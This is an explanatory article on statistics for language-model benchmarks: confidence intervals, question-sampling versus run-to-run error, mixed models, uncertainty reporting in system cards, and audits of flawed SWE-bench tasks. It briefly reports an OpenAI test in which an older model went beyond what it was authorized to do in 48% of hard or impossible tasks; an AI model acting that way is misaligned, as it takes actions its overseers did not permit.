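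Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran newer simulations, including some on small samples from real benchmark results, and gives similar advice. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one model's right-or-wrong scores and warns against the bootstrap below 100 questions. For paired scores, Arawjo found that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues performs worse beyond about 125 questions, and prefers an interval by Bonett and Price. For each model, that method adds one to the number of questions only that model got right. In the example above, it moves the lower end of the interval for the 5-point lead from 0.2 to 0.05, so the evidence against a tie is weaker than it first appeared.

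Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many questions a benchmark needs for the standard interval to be safe. They argue that the number depends on the case, and that the better methods are as easy to use and no worse for large benchmarks.

A better formula doesn't determine whether the interval describes new answers to the same questions or a new set of questions. The lay summary of *Position* describes a confidence interval as the range where the score would usually fall "if we were to run the benchmark many times". That reading does little harm in the basic simulation, where every question has the same chance of a right answer, because scores vary as much with new answers as with new questions. On a real benchmark, some questions are much harder than others, so the interval is wider than the spread of scores from reruns on the same questions.

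### Two accuracies, two intervals

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) starts from the difference between rerunning old questions and drawing new ones. It shows that benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need separate calculations of uncertainty.

The 200-question example shows why. Suppose the model always solves 120 of the questions, never solves 20, and has an even chance on the other 60. Its benchmark accuracy is 75%. In a rerun only the 60 uncertain questions can change, so the standard error of one run around benchmark accuracy is 1.9 points, against the 3.1 points from the standard formula. Now suppose the evaluator collects eight answers per question, 1,600 in all, and again finds an average of 75%. Three calculations are possible:

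| What the calculation uses | 95% margin | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the eight marks within each question | ± 1.3 | Benchmark accuracy |
| All 1,600 marks, as if from separate questions | ± 2.1 | Neither |
| Spread of the 200 question averages | ± 4.8 | Generalized accuracy |

The middle row shows a common mistake. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a code generation study in which intervals computed from pooled runs were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as they should be for new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), also about code generation, advises evaluators never to pool runs and to compute the interval by resampling whole problems.

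Ye also describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly. With 200 questions, the standard formula still gives a margin of 7 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy because another draw of questions could easily include more or fewer that the model can solve.

Keller and colleagues compared the methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the standard formula, which uses one answer per question, gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, where using several answers per question narrowed the interval. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized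 accuracy. A developer can then correctly report that one model is better on GPQA-Diamond without having enough evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

Ye and Miller partly disagree about which target suits a comparison of models. For Ye, the fixed questions are the right target both for comparing two models on the same problems and for reporting performance on a published benchmark. Miller analyzes such comparisons as evidence about the superpopulation. Both approaches are coherent but estimate different things, and someone choosing a model for new work needs Miller's. Ye agrees that the superpopulation is the target when the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks.

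### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also propose a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, a method that is well established in other fields but that AI evaluators seldom use. "Mixed" refers to its two kinds of quantity. A *fixed effect* is a separate number for each thing the analyst wants to know about individually, such as each language model. A *random effect* is a draw from a larger population, such as each question. In a simple version, the analysis has five steps:

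1. **Treat each mark as a weighted coin flip.** Model i answers question j correctly with some unknown probability p.
2. **Convert the probability to log-odds**, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 82% becomes 1.5 and 18% becomes −1.5. Log-odds can take any value, so adding to them never produces a probability above 100%.
3. **Write the log-odds as a sum**, the ability of model i plus an effect for question j. The effect is negative for a hard question and positive for an easy one. The question effects are draws from a bell curve with an average of zero and an unknown spread.
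4. **Fit the model.** Software finds the abilities and the spread that best account for all the marks of all the models together. It also estimates how precisely the data determine them.
5. **Convert back to accuracy.** Generalized accuracy is the average probability of a right answer over the whole bell curve of questions. With an ability of 1.5 and a spread of 2, a model has an 82% chance on a question of middling difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is only about 71%, because hard questions cost it more than easy ones gain.

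*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a similar statistical model to compare how language models answer yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The statistical model has a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper.

On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as the bell curve in step 3. A test on which most questions are either trivial or impossible for current models would fit that curve badly. NIST says that the GLMM performs well when it is well specified, and that evaluators can partly check the assumptions against the data. Arawjo adds that such models are hard to fit to small samples.

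A GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is. For the 22 models, chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond. Questions that their writers had labeled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students, and expert-level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

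Another use is to split a benchmark's variance into variation between questions and variation between attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on "Penguins in a Table", but their accuracy varied more between its questions. So despite the similar averages, more answers per question would reduce the uncertainty relatively well for "Formal Fallacies", while "Penguins in a Table" needs more questions. Keller and colleagues made the same split for Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test, to compare languages.

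### Did anyone draw the questions from a pool?

Every interval for generalized accuracy so far, including the GLMM's, depends on the assumption that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from a superpopulation. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, object that the questions are generally not a random sample from any real-world distribution of interest, and that the distribution of interest depends on the use. For example, a hospital and a law firm may consult the same benchmark, but no single pool of questions represents the work of both.

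In some evaluations the pool does exist. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews. A team may have thousands of abstracts, check the model on a random subset and then decide whether to let it screen the rest. The interval from the subset applies to the remaining abstracts because the team drew the subset at random from the same pool. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) samples a smaller test by a known rule from a dataset about money laundering. It reports the sampling error separately from the variation between runs, and neither is always larger.

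Most benchmarks are not sampled from an existing list of questions. The most natural pool is then the questions that the process that built the benchmark would have produced if it had continued with the same writers, sources and filters. If the builders discarded every question that an older model could solve, the interval covers accuracy on questions that survive such a filter. NIST defines generalized accuracy over questions "similar to those in the benchmark", and in practice the process determines which questions are similar.

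Even for that pool, the standard error can be too large or too small. Contest organizers usually arrange a paper to run from easy to hard. If every year's paper has the same mix of difficulties, its average difficulty changes less from year to year than it would with random draws, and the standard interval is too wide for next year's paper. But if the organizers' tastes change or a new committee takes over, all the questions in a paper can become harder or easier together, and the interval can be too narrow.

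For a claim about contest problems in general, the problems in this year's paper are in effect one large group. The clustered standard error depends on how much groups differ, which an evaluator can't estimate from only one group. Omitting this variation can greatly reduce coverage. In the computer-use simulations, leaving out the level of scenarios cut it from 95% to 56%. An evaluator can't calculate from a single benchmark how much it differs from others its builders might have made.

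### Why keep an imagined pool?

If the pool is imaginary, an evaluator could report only benchmark accuracy. LLM4SCREENLIT comes close to this position. It says that a study that tests models on a single dataset and publishes the full counts of right and wrong decisions may omit confidence intervals. Its reason is that an interval means little unless it is clear which population the interval applies to.

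The main argument against giving up the pool predates language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recalls a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs at random and test people on them. One finds significantly higher results for nouns, the other for verbs. Each finding may be sound for the words in that experiment. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general without accounting for the choice of words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Testing more people on the same words would not correct it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts that researchers in the field responded by adopting mixed models, with the words as random effects.

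Treating questions as fixed always makes a result look more precise, and the same happens with other parts of an evaluation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examined ratings of language learners' writing by a panel of three language models. One measure of reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the analysis treated those three models as the only ones of interest. According to the paper, the higher figure is valid only for the narrower claim about how this particular panel judges.

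Most readers take a score of 75% on 200 questions as information about the model, so they generalize to other questions whether or not the evaluator gives a margin for doing so. The interval of ± 1.3 is far too narrow for that purpose, while the interval of ± 4.8 at least accounts for chance in which questions were drawn. Anthropic defends the assumption by arguing that if someone built a new test with the same distribution of difficulty, the original conclusions should generally hold.

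A confidence interval on a benchmark score covers the variation from drawing new questions by the same process, so it is worth computing but should be read narrowly. It works best as a minimum test. If a lead disappears once the evaluator allows for a new draw of questions, the results don't support a claim that one model is better in general, whatever pool the questions are taken to represent. If the lead survives, the claim holds for questions that the same process would have produced. *CodeLift* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, words its claim with about the right care when it says that its intervals "measure variation across issues with the trained models and sampled attempts fixed".

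## What uncertainty do published results report?

Most published benchmark scores have no estimate of uncertainty, and many published error bars have no label explaining what they cover. The best count is in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

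### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review is mainly about *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened their titles and abstracts, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the automated screening found 8 of the 9 that a person would have included.

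One expert coded each paper with a questionnaire about the ability being tested, the task, the scoring rule and the claims. A second expert repeated the coding for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply, but the coding errors would have to be heavily skewed in one direction for the true figure to be a majority rather than 16%.

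The 16.0% also includes any kind of uncertainty estimate, whether it reflects reruns of the model on the same questions or a new draw of questions. The share of papers with an interval for generalized accuracy can therefore only be smaller.

Such an interval assumes that the questions are random draws, but few benchmark builders choose them that way. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used no other method. More often, the builders defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked questions within it (55.2%), or took every question that met some rule (46.2%). These percentages overlap because many benchmarks combined methods.

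Others used *convenience sampling*, taking whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, for a total of 39%. Later in the paper, however, they give 27.0% as the share that used it at all. Their example of the risk is AIME, the math contest in "A Sober Look". Contestants may not use calculators, so the organizers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

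Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to. About a third (32.4%) compared models with people, and 35.2% compared the results with another benchmark of the same ability. The experts found few outright overclaims, judging claims consistent with the paper's own definition of the ability in 435 codings and inconsistent in 18. Almost half of the definitions were contested, however, so a claim that matches its paper's definition of "reasoning" can still mislead a reader who defines it differently.

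The review covers papers only through 2024, the year Miller's guide appeared, so hardly any of them could have followed the guide. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders, which has eight parts:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately.
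2. Measure only that ability. Check how much the required answer format affects scores, and validate any software that extracts answers.
3. Sample questions so that they represent the whole range of tasks, check their quality, and include variations that are known to trip up language models.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, document the changes and compare results on the two versions.
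5. Prepare for contamination with detection tests and a set of withheld questions, and find out whether the source material is common in training data.
6. Report the number of questions and justify it, give uncertainty estimates for all main scores, describe any human raters, and use scoring that preserves disagreement on subjective questions.
7. Analyze the errors, and check whether they come from something other than the ability being tested.
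8. Justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications, explain the choice of tasks and scoring, compare it with similar tests, and discuss its limitations.

They suggest that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skipped.

Part 6 would improve most papers, but it doesn't require authors to state which source of randomness an estimate covers. Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and credit its paper for reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. A paper could therefore satisfy the item with an error bar that doesn't account for the choice of questions.

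### Companies, evaluators and leaderboards

Readers find most scores for leading models in company documents and on leaderboards. Developers usually publish a *system card* or model card, which describes a model and the tests it went through. The examples below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). They also draw on a summary by the independent evaluator METR (2026) of its tests of a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes the leaderboard, AA-3D, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by the 3D scenes they build.

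| Published result | Error bar | What varies in it | Claim beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main results table | None (averages of five trials) | – | Fable 5.1 is "more capable than Fable 5" |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench-Science | Standard error, 3.5 to 4.5 points | Mostly tasks | 52.6% on 70 scientific computing tasks |
| Anthropic, ProgramBench | 95% interval | Tasks | Agents working in teams reach the same score sooner |
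| Anthropic, Chartography | 95% interval | Not stated | Without tools, Fable 5.1 reads charts better than earlier Claude models |
| OpenAI, test of staying within scope | None beside the figures | – | GPT-6 Astra is "our most aligned model" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Methods are on a separate page | – | Results on a range of benchmarks |
| METR, Mythos 5.2 | Uncertainty in words | – | A "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" |
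| AA-3D leaderboard | 95% interval, about ± 25 Elo | Not stated by EconoTimes | First place on 55 tasks |

Even within one document, reporting practice varies from test to test. Chartography has 100 tasks about specialized charts, and Fable 5.1 averaged 42.6% on it over five runs, 6 points more than Fable 5. Anthropic labels the bars in its chart "95% CI" but does not say what was resampled. The margin would be about 4 points if the calculation pooled all 500 answers, but it could be nearly 10 if the tasks were the units. For ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild existing programs, Anthropic says that it computed the intervals from the variance across tasks, which is all a reader needs to know to interpret them.

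Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found similar gaps elsewhere. Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards, labels the margin after each average only as a "range". The research group Epoch AI labels its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Google DeepMind reported plain standard errors for a system of agents that does mathematics. Arawjo found clearly labeled 95% intervals only from METR, in its estimates of how long a task models can complete.

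Most published error bars extend one standard error to each side, which makes them about half as wide as a 95% interval. Two equally good models can have bars that don't overlap, though readers tend to treat this as proof of a difference. If two models have equal standard errors and their bars just touch, their scores differ by two standard errors. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 times as large as either model's, so two equally good models would differ by that much or more about 16% of the time. For 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

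Anthropic described some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that this could mean a standard error or a confidence interval of any level. But "within problems" does indicate that the answers to each problem were resampled while the problems stayed the same, so the bars, whatever their width, describe only accuracy on that benchmark.

AA-3D scores are *Elo ratings*, which are calculated by comparing models two at a time. Fable 5.2 scores 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1,204. Under the usual Elo formula, this 67-point gap means that Fable would win about 60% of comparisons with Sonnet. Fable's interval, 1,246 to 1,297, is above Sonnet's, 1,176 to 1,232. If the intervals come from resampling the comparisons, collecting more votes on scenes for the same 55 tasks would narrow them, but wouldn't show whether Fable would also lead on 55 other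 tasks.

An error bar can also leave out problems with the questions. Epoch AI estimates in *SWE-bench Verified*, a description of how it runs that coding benchmark, that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. It also excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably far less. Other developers have excluded different numbers of tasks, so scores under the same benchmark name don't always come from the same questions.

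### Two standard errors in one system card

Anthropic's account of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific research tasks, has the best-worded uncertainty statement in these documents. Fable 5.1 attempted each task ten times and solved 52.6% on average, compared with 29.0% for Claude Opus 5. The standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that on two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so "most of the uncertainty comes from tasks rather than run-to-run variance".

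From that sentence, readers learn that more runs would hardly help and why, and anyone can check the reason against the results. The lead over Opus 5 is large enough to hold up even with the wider standard error and without pairing the tasks.

The same page reports uncertainty less satisfactorily for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. Anthropic ran each task 10 times for Mythos 5.1 and 15 times for three other models. It gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points and notes that those for Terminal-Bench-Science are about twice as large despite similar numbers of trials.

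Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated either set, but the figures suggest that it treated each trial as a separate task. On that assumption, the standard formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8% over 990 trials, and 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9% over 660 trials. Both match the published range, as do the results for the other two models. If the tasks were the units, standard errors this small would require a model to have nearly the same chance of success on all 66 tasks. If the tasks differed as much as those in Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard error would be about 4 points.

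So Anthropic probably pooled all the trials, the mistake described in the previous section, which would make the standard errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 too small for generalizing to new tasks. This matters for close comparisons, such as Fable 5.1's 55.8% against Opus 5's 52.3%. Their bars of one standard error don't overlap, but even if all the trials were independent, the lead would be only 1.6 standard errors of the difference, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

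For its legal benchmark, the same card uses yet another format. It gives the share of 1,235 tasks that Fable 5.1 fully completed as 19.09%, "± 0.92, n=5". The 5 is presumably the number of runs. The 0.92 could be the standard deviation of those runs or the standard error of their average, and it could also include variation from the choice of tasks.

### General claims beside narrow evidence

Anthropic begins the introduction to its main results table with the claim that "Claude Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5". According to a note under the table, scores are averages over five trials unless otherwise stated. The five trials mainly support the individual scores, although a reader could easily take them as support for the general claim.

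Anthropic does not make that argument. The rest of the sentence is about performance on "many benchmarks", and the summary at the front of the card says that the new model does better on most of the evaluations. The table also shows the losses. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, Fable 5.1 scores 62.1% and its predecessor 63.3%.

Comparing results across the table's benchmarks gives some evidence of a general improvement. Fable 5.1 is ahead of Fable 5 in 12 of the 14 rows. If the two models were equally good and the rows were independent, a result at least that favorable would occur less than 1% of the time. The rows aren't independent, since three are versions of SWE-bench and two are versions of one exam, and Anthropic chose which benchmarks to include. Still, the agreement between different kinds of test is better evidence of general capability than a sixth trial of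 each would be.

The table also bolds the best score in each row, however small the lead. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems, Opus 5's 89.5% is in bold, though it beats Fable 5.1's 89.1% by about one problem. Anthropic is more careful where it has confidence intervals from an outside evaluator. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that Artificial Analysis runs, Fable 5.1's results at two effort settings differ by 18 Elo points, and Anthropic describes them as matching within the confidence interval.

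OpenAI's announcement also makes a broader claim, that "Astra is our most aligned model". *Aligned* here means that the model acts as its developers and users intend. The evidence in the same paragraph is a new test of whether a model goes beyond what it was authorized to do when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

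OpenAI presents this as one of its tests of alignment and compares Astra only with its own models. It does not claim that Astra never oversteps. The paragraph doesn't give the number of cases, which a reader needs to interpret a zero. Wilson's interval reaches 7% for no failures in 50 cases and 0.4% for no failures in 1,000. Neither interval applies to situations unlike those in the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles this better. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That sentence would have prevented most misreadings if it had appeared beside the 0%. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". This could mean either that chance is an unlikely explanation for the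 difference, as in statistics, or that Astra is much safer, as in ordinary English.

A report can convey uncertainty without an error bar, as METR's summary does. METR says that it based its judgment about Mythos 5.2 mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. It also limits the claim to "verifiable tasks", whose results can be checked. Readers can therefore see that the evidence is narrow. A margin of error calculated from many attempts at that one task would have looked more exact but been less informative.

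A claim that a model can do something needs no interval, because one success is enough to establish it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Measuring how often the models can formalize proofs would require repeated attempts at different theorems.

### Why error bars are missing or unclear

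Cost is the easiest reason to document. On FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long programming tasks in Anthropic's card, the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on a task, and each task gets five trials. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model generated 275 million tokens on the company's collection of benchmarks. At the list price of $40 per million, the output alone costs $11,000.

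These costs are a reason to limit the number of runs, but they don't explain a missing error bar, since a single run is enough to calculate the standard interval. Anthropic already had five trials per task for most of the results in its main table.

Habit is probably a bigger reason that published results omit uncertainty. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR machine learning conference, says that evaluators often treat language models as if they always gave the same output. A results table with one number per cell fits that view. In a 2025 model card, Google stated that all its Gemini 2.5 Pro scores were pass@1 at default sampling settings. This describes how the answers were produced, but not how much the scores might vary. The conference post argues that the statistical tools already exist but are adopted unevenly. Arawjo has recently seen more error bars from developers.

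Developers may also be unsure which error bar to print. A science test might have 198 questions from three subjects, with ten answers to each question from one trained model. Its sample size is 1,980, 198, 3 or 1, depending on whether the claim is about new answers, new questions, new subjects or newly trained models. An unexplained error bar can mislead readers more than a score with no error bar, which is a good reason to label it. The label can be short, as on Anthropic's ProgramBench chart.

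An evaluator who shares the last section's doubts about an imagined pool of questions can still report the decoding error for the fixed questions, so those doubts don't justify leaving out error bars altogether.

Competition discourages developers from reporting confidence intervals. They publish tables of results partly to show that their model beats others, and intervals would make many small leads look like ties. A company that prints intervals beside a rival's score that has none may look less sure of its own model. Developers also have little time between releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list on its website, has 16 entries for Gemini models published or updated between January and early November 2026.

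Anthropic takes most scores for competitors' models from the developers' publications or from leaderboards, and it can't calculate a paired interval without a competitor's results on each question. The models may also have been tested on different sets of questions. On BenchCAD, a test of writing code for 3D parts, Anthropic used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files, while the OpenAI score in the same chart comes from all of them.

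A developer can still compare its new model with its own previous one. Anthropic ran both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on many of the same tasks, so it could calculate a paired interval for each of those improvements without a competitor's data.

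## How can a score be precise and still wrong?

A score is precise if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same number, but it is still wrong as evidence for a claim if that number is far from the quantity the claim is about. Error bars like those in Anthropic's system card describe only precision.

### Three parts of an error

Suppose a developer uses a benchmark score to claim something about a model's accuracy on questions it has never seen. The gap between the score and that accuracy has three parts:

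> error of the claim = decoding error + question-sampling error + systematic error

*Decoding error* is the gap between the score and the model's benchmark accuracy. *Question-sampling error* is the gap between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, the model's average over the pool that the questions came from. *Systematic error* here is the gap between generalized accuracy and the accuracy the claim is about. It arises when the pool is wrong for the claim, for example because the model trained on some of its questions, or when the grader rejects correct answers.

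Repeated runs shrink only the first part, and more questions from the same source shrink the first two. Neither changes the third.

### A thousand questions, 300 of them leaked

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30% of which were in the model's training data along with their answers. The model always gets those right, and it has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Its expected score is 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, but its accuracy on fresh questions is 60%, so the systematic error is 12 points.

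For one run, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 points. Most of that is decoding error, which averaging 64 runs reduces from 1.3 points to 0.16. The question-sampling part is 0.58 points, and in this example it comes entirely from chance variation in the number of leaked questions. That number typically varies by 14 or 15 in a draw of 1,000, and each leaked question adds an average of 0.4 right answers compared with a fresh one.

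| Questions | Runs | Decoding only | Decoding and questions | Systematic error | Distance from the true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 12 | 8 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 12 | 20 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 6,400 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 12 | 21 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 12 | 63 standard errors |

With 64 runs, the 95% interval extends from 70.8% to 73.2%, and the true figure of 60% lies about 20 standard errors below the score. Averaging more runs or adding questions from the same leaky source narrows the interval around the wrong value but barely makes the estimate more accurate. Its typical distance from 60% is 12.1 points after one run and 12.0 after 64. One answer to each of 17 fresh questions would estimate the 60% about as well as those 64,000 answers.

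Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and the smaller one 2,700. Both overestimated how many adults had received a first dose. The larger survey had narrower confidence intervals, but its error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one.

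An evaluator who knew that exactly 30% of the questions had leaked could correct the score by subtracting the 30 points and dividing the remaining 42 by 0.7, which gives 60%. The same arithmetic works for faulty questions. In an example from *UniCode* (2025), a paper on evaluating code reasoning, 6% of the tasks are faulty and a model with a true accuracy of 80% passes half of those, so its score is 1.8 points too low. The 95% sampling margin is also 1.8 points on a test of about 2,000 tasks, so on a larger test the error from faulty tasks exceeds the sampling margin. *UniCode* considers a small share of faulty tasks manageable if evaluators check a random sample of tasks to estimate an upper limit on that share.

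The correction is much less useful when the share of leaked questions is large and uncertain. If the evaluator in the 1,000-question example knew only that between 20% and 40% of the questions had leaked, the accuracy on fresh questions could be anywhere from 53% to 65%, and more runs would not narrow that range.

### Two models trained on random leaks

Wang uses a more extreme leak to criticize the training curve, a plot of a model's benchmark score during training. In Wang's example, each question on a 100-question test has a 50% chance of leaking into model A's training data and the same chance of leaking into model B's. By luck, more questions leak to B, say 55 against A's 50. Each model gets its leaked questions right and all the others wrong.

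B's curve settles above A's. Neither model has any decoding variance, so every rerun gives B 55 and A 50, and anyone who judges by repeated runs will be certain that B is better. But the models differ on about half of the questions, so the paired standard error from resampling the questions is about 7 points. B's 5-point lead is well within that noise. As Wang says, any method that accounts for question variance will correctly find that B is not better than A.

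The same method would give A a score of 50% with an interval from 40% to 60%, although A's accuracy on new questions is zero. A's marks look like those of a model that has learned to solve half the questions and never solves the rest. No calculation that uses only the marks can distinguish the two models, so resampling cannot detect the leak, even though it can show that B was luckier in which questions leaked.

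Even the comparison between the models is correct only if leaks are equally likely for both. Suppose B's developer had collected more data, so that each question had a 55% chance of leaking to B and a 50% chance of leaking to A. On a test of 1,000 questions, B's expected lead would be 2.2 standard errors. Resampling would then confirm B's advantage, even though it came entirely from leaked answers.

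### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

On a real benchmark, someone has to look for these errors by reading the questions and answers. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise. OpenAI had built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping the 500 that passed.

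A model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution must pass all of a set of hidden tests taken from the original developers' fix. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

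It chose the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a specific implementation. One issue asks a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
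- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things the issue doesn't mention. One fix to a mathematics library had resolved three separate issues. The benchmark describes only the third but tests all three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fit neither group.

A model that chooses a sensible name other than `get_annotation` fails every time. Sixty-four failures in 64 runs have no spread, and they look like strong evidence that the model lacks a skill. The repeated runs still helped the engineers see where to look, but someone had to read the issue and the tests to find out what was wrong.

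The 59.4% applies only to the selected problems, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* incorrectly reported it as the share of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

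Because the audit selected problems that o3 had failed, it was much better at finding errors that lower scores than at finding weak tests that raise them. If a problem's tests were so weak that o3 passed them every time with a wrong solution, the reviewers never saw the problem.

OpenAI did find signs of a different error that raises scores. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue text. This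 is good evidence of exposure in training, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems it affected or how many points it added.

Exposure also changes how much narrow tests lower a model's score. A model whose training data never mentioned the `edit_only` parameter will probably fail, while one that memorized the release notes can pass. The benchmark's ranking therefore depends partly on what was in each model's training data.

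Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used 35 published runs to measure the effect of unstated names on another coding benchmark. Agents failed 80.6% of the time when the tests depended on a name or file path that they could not infer, compared with 48.4% for similar work without that problem. Removing the affected tests shifted scores but left the overall ranking largely intact, so the flaw can greatly distort what a score means while having little effect on the order of the models.

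### Five months later, SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks from Scale AI. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026.

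OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

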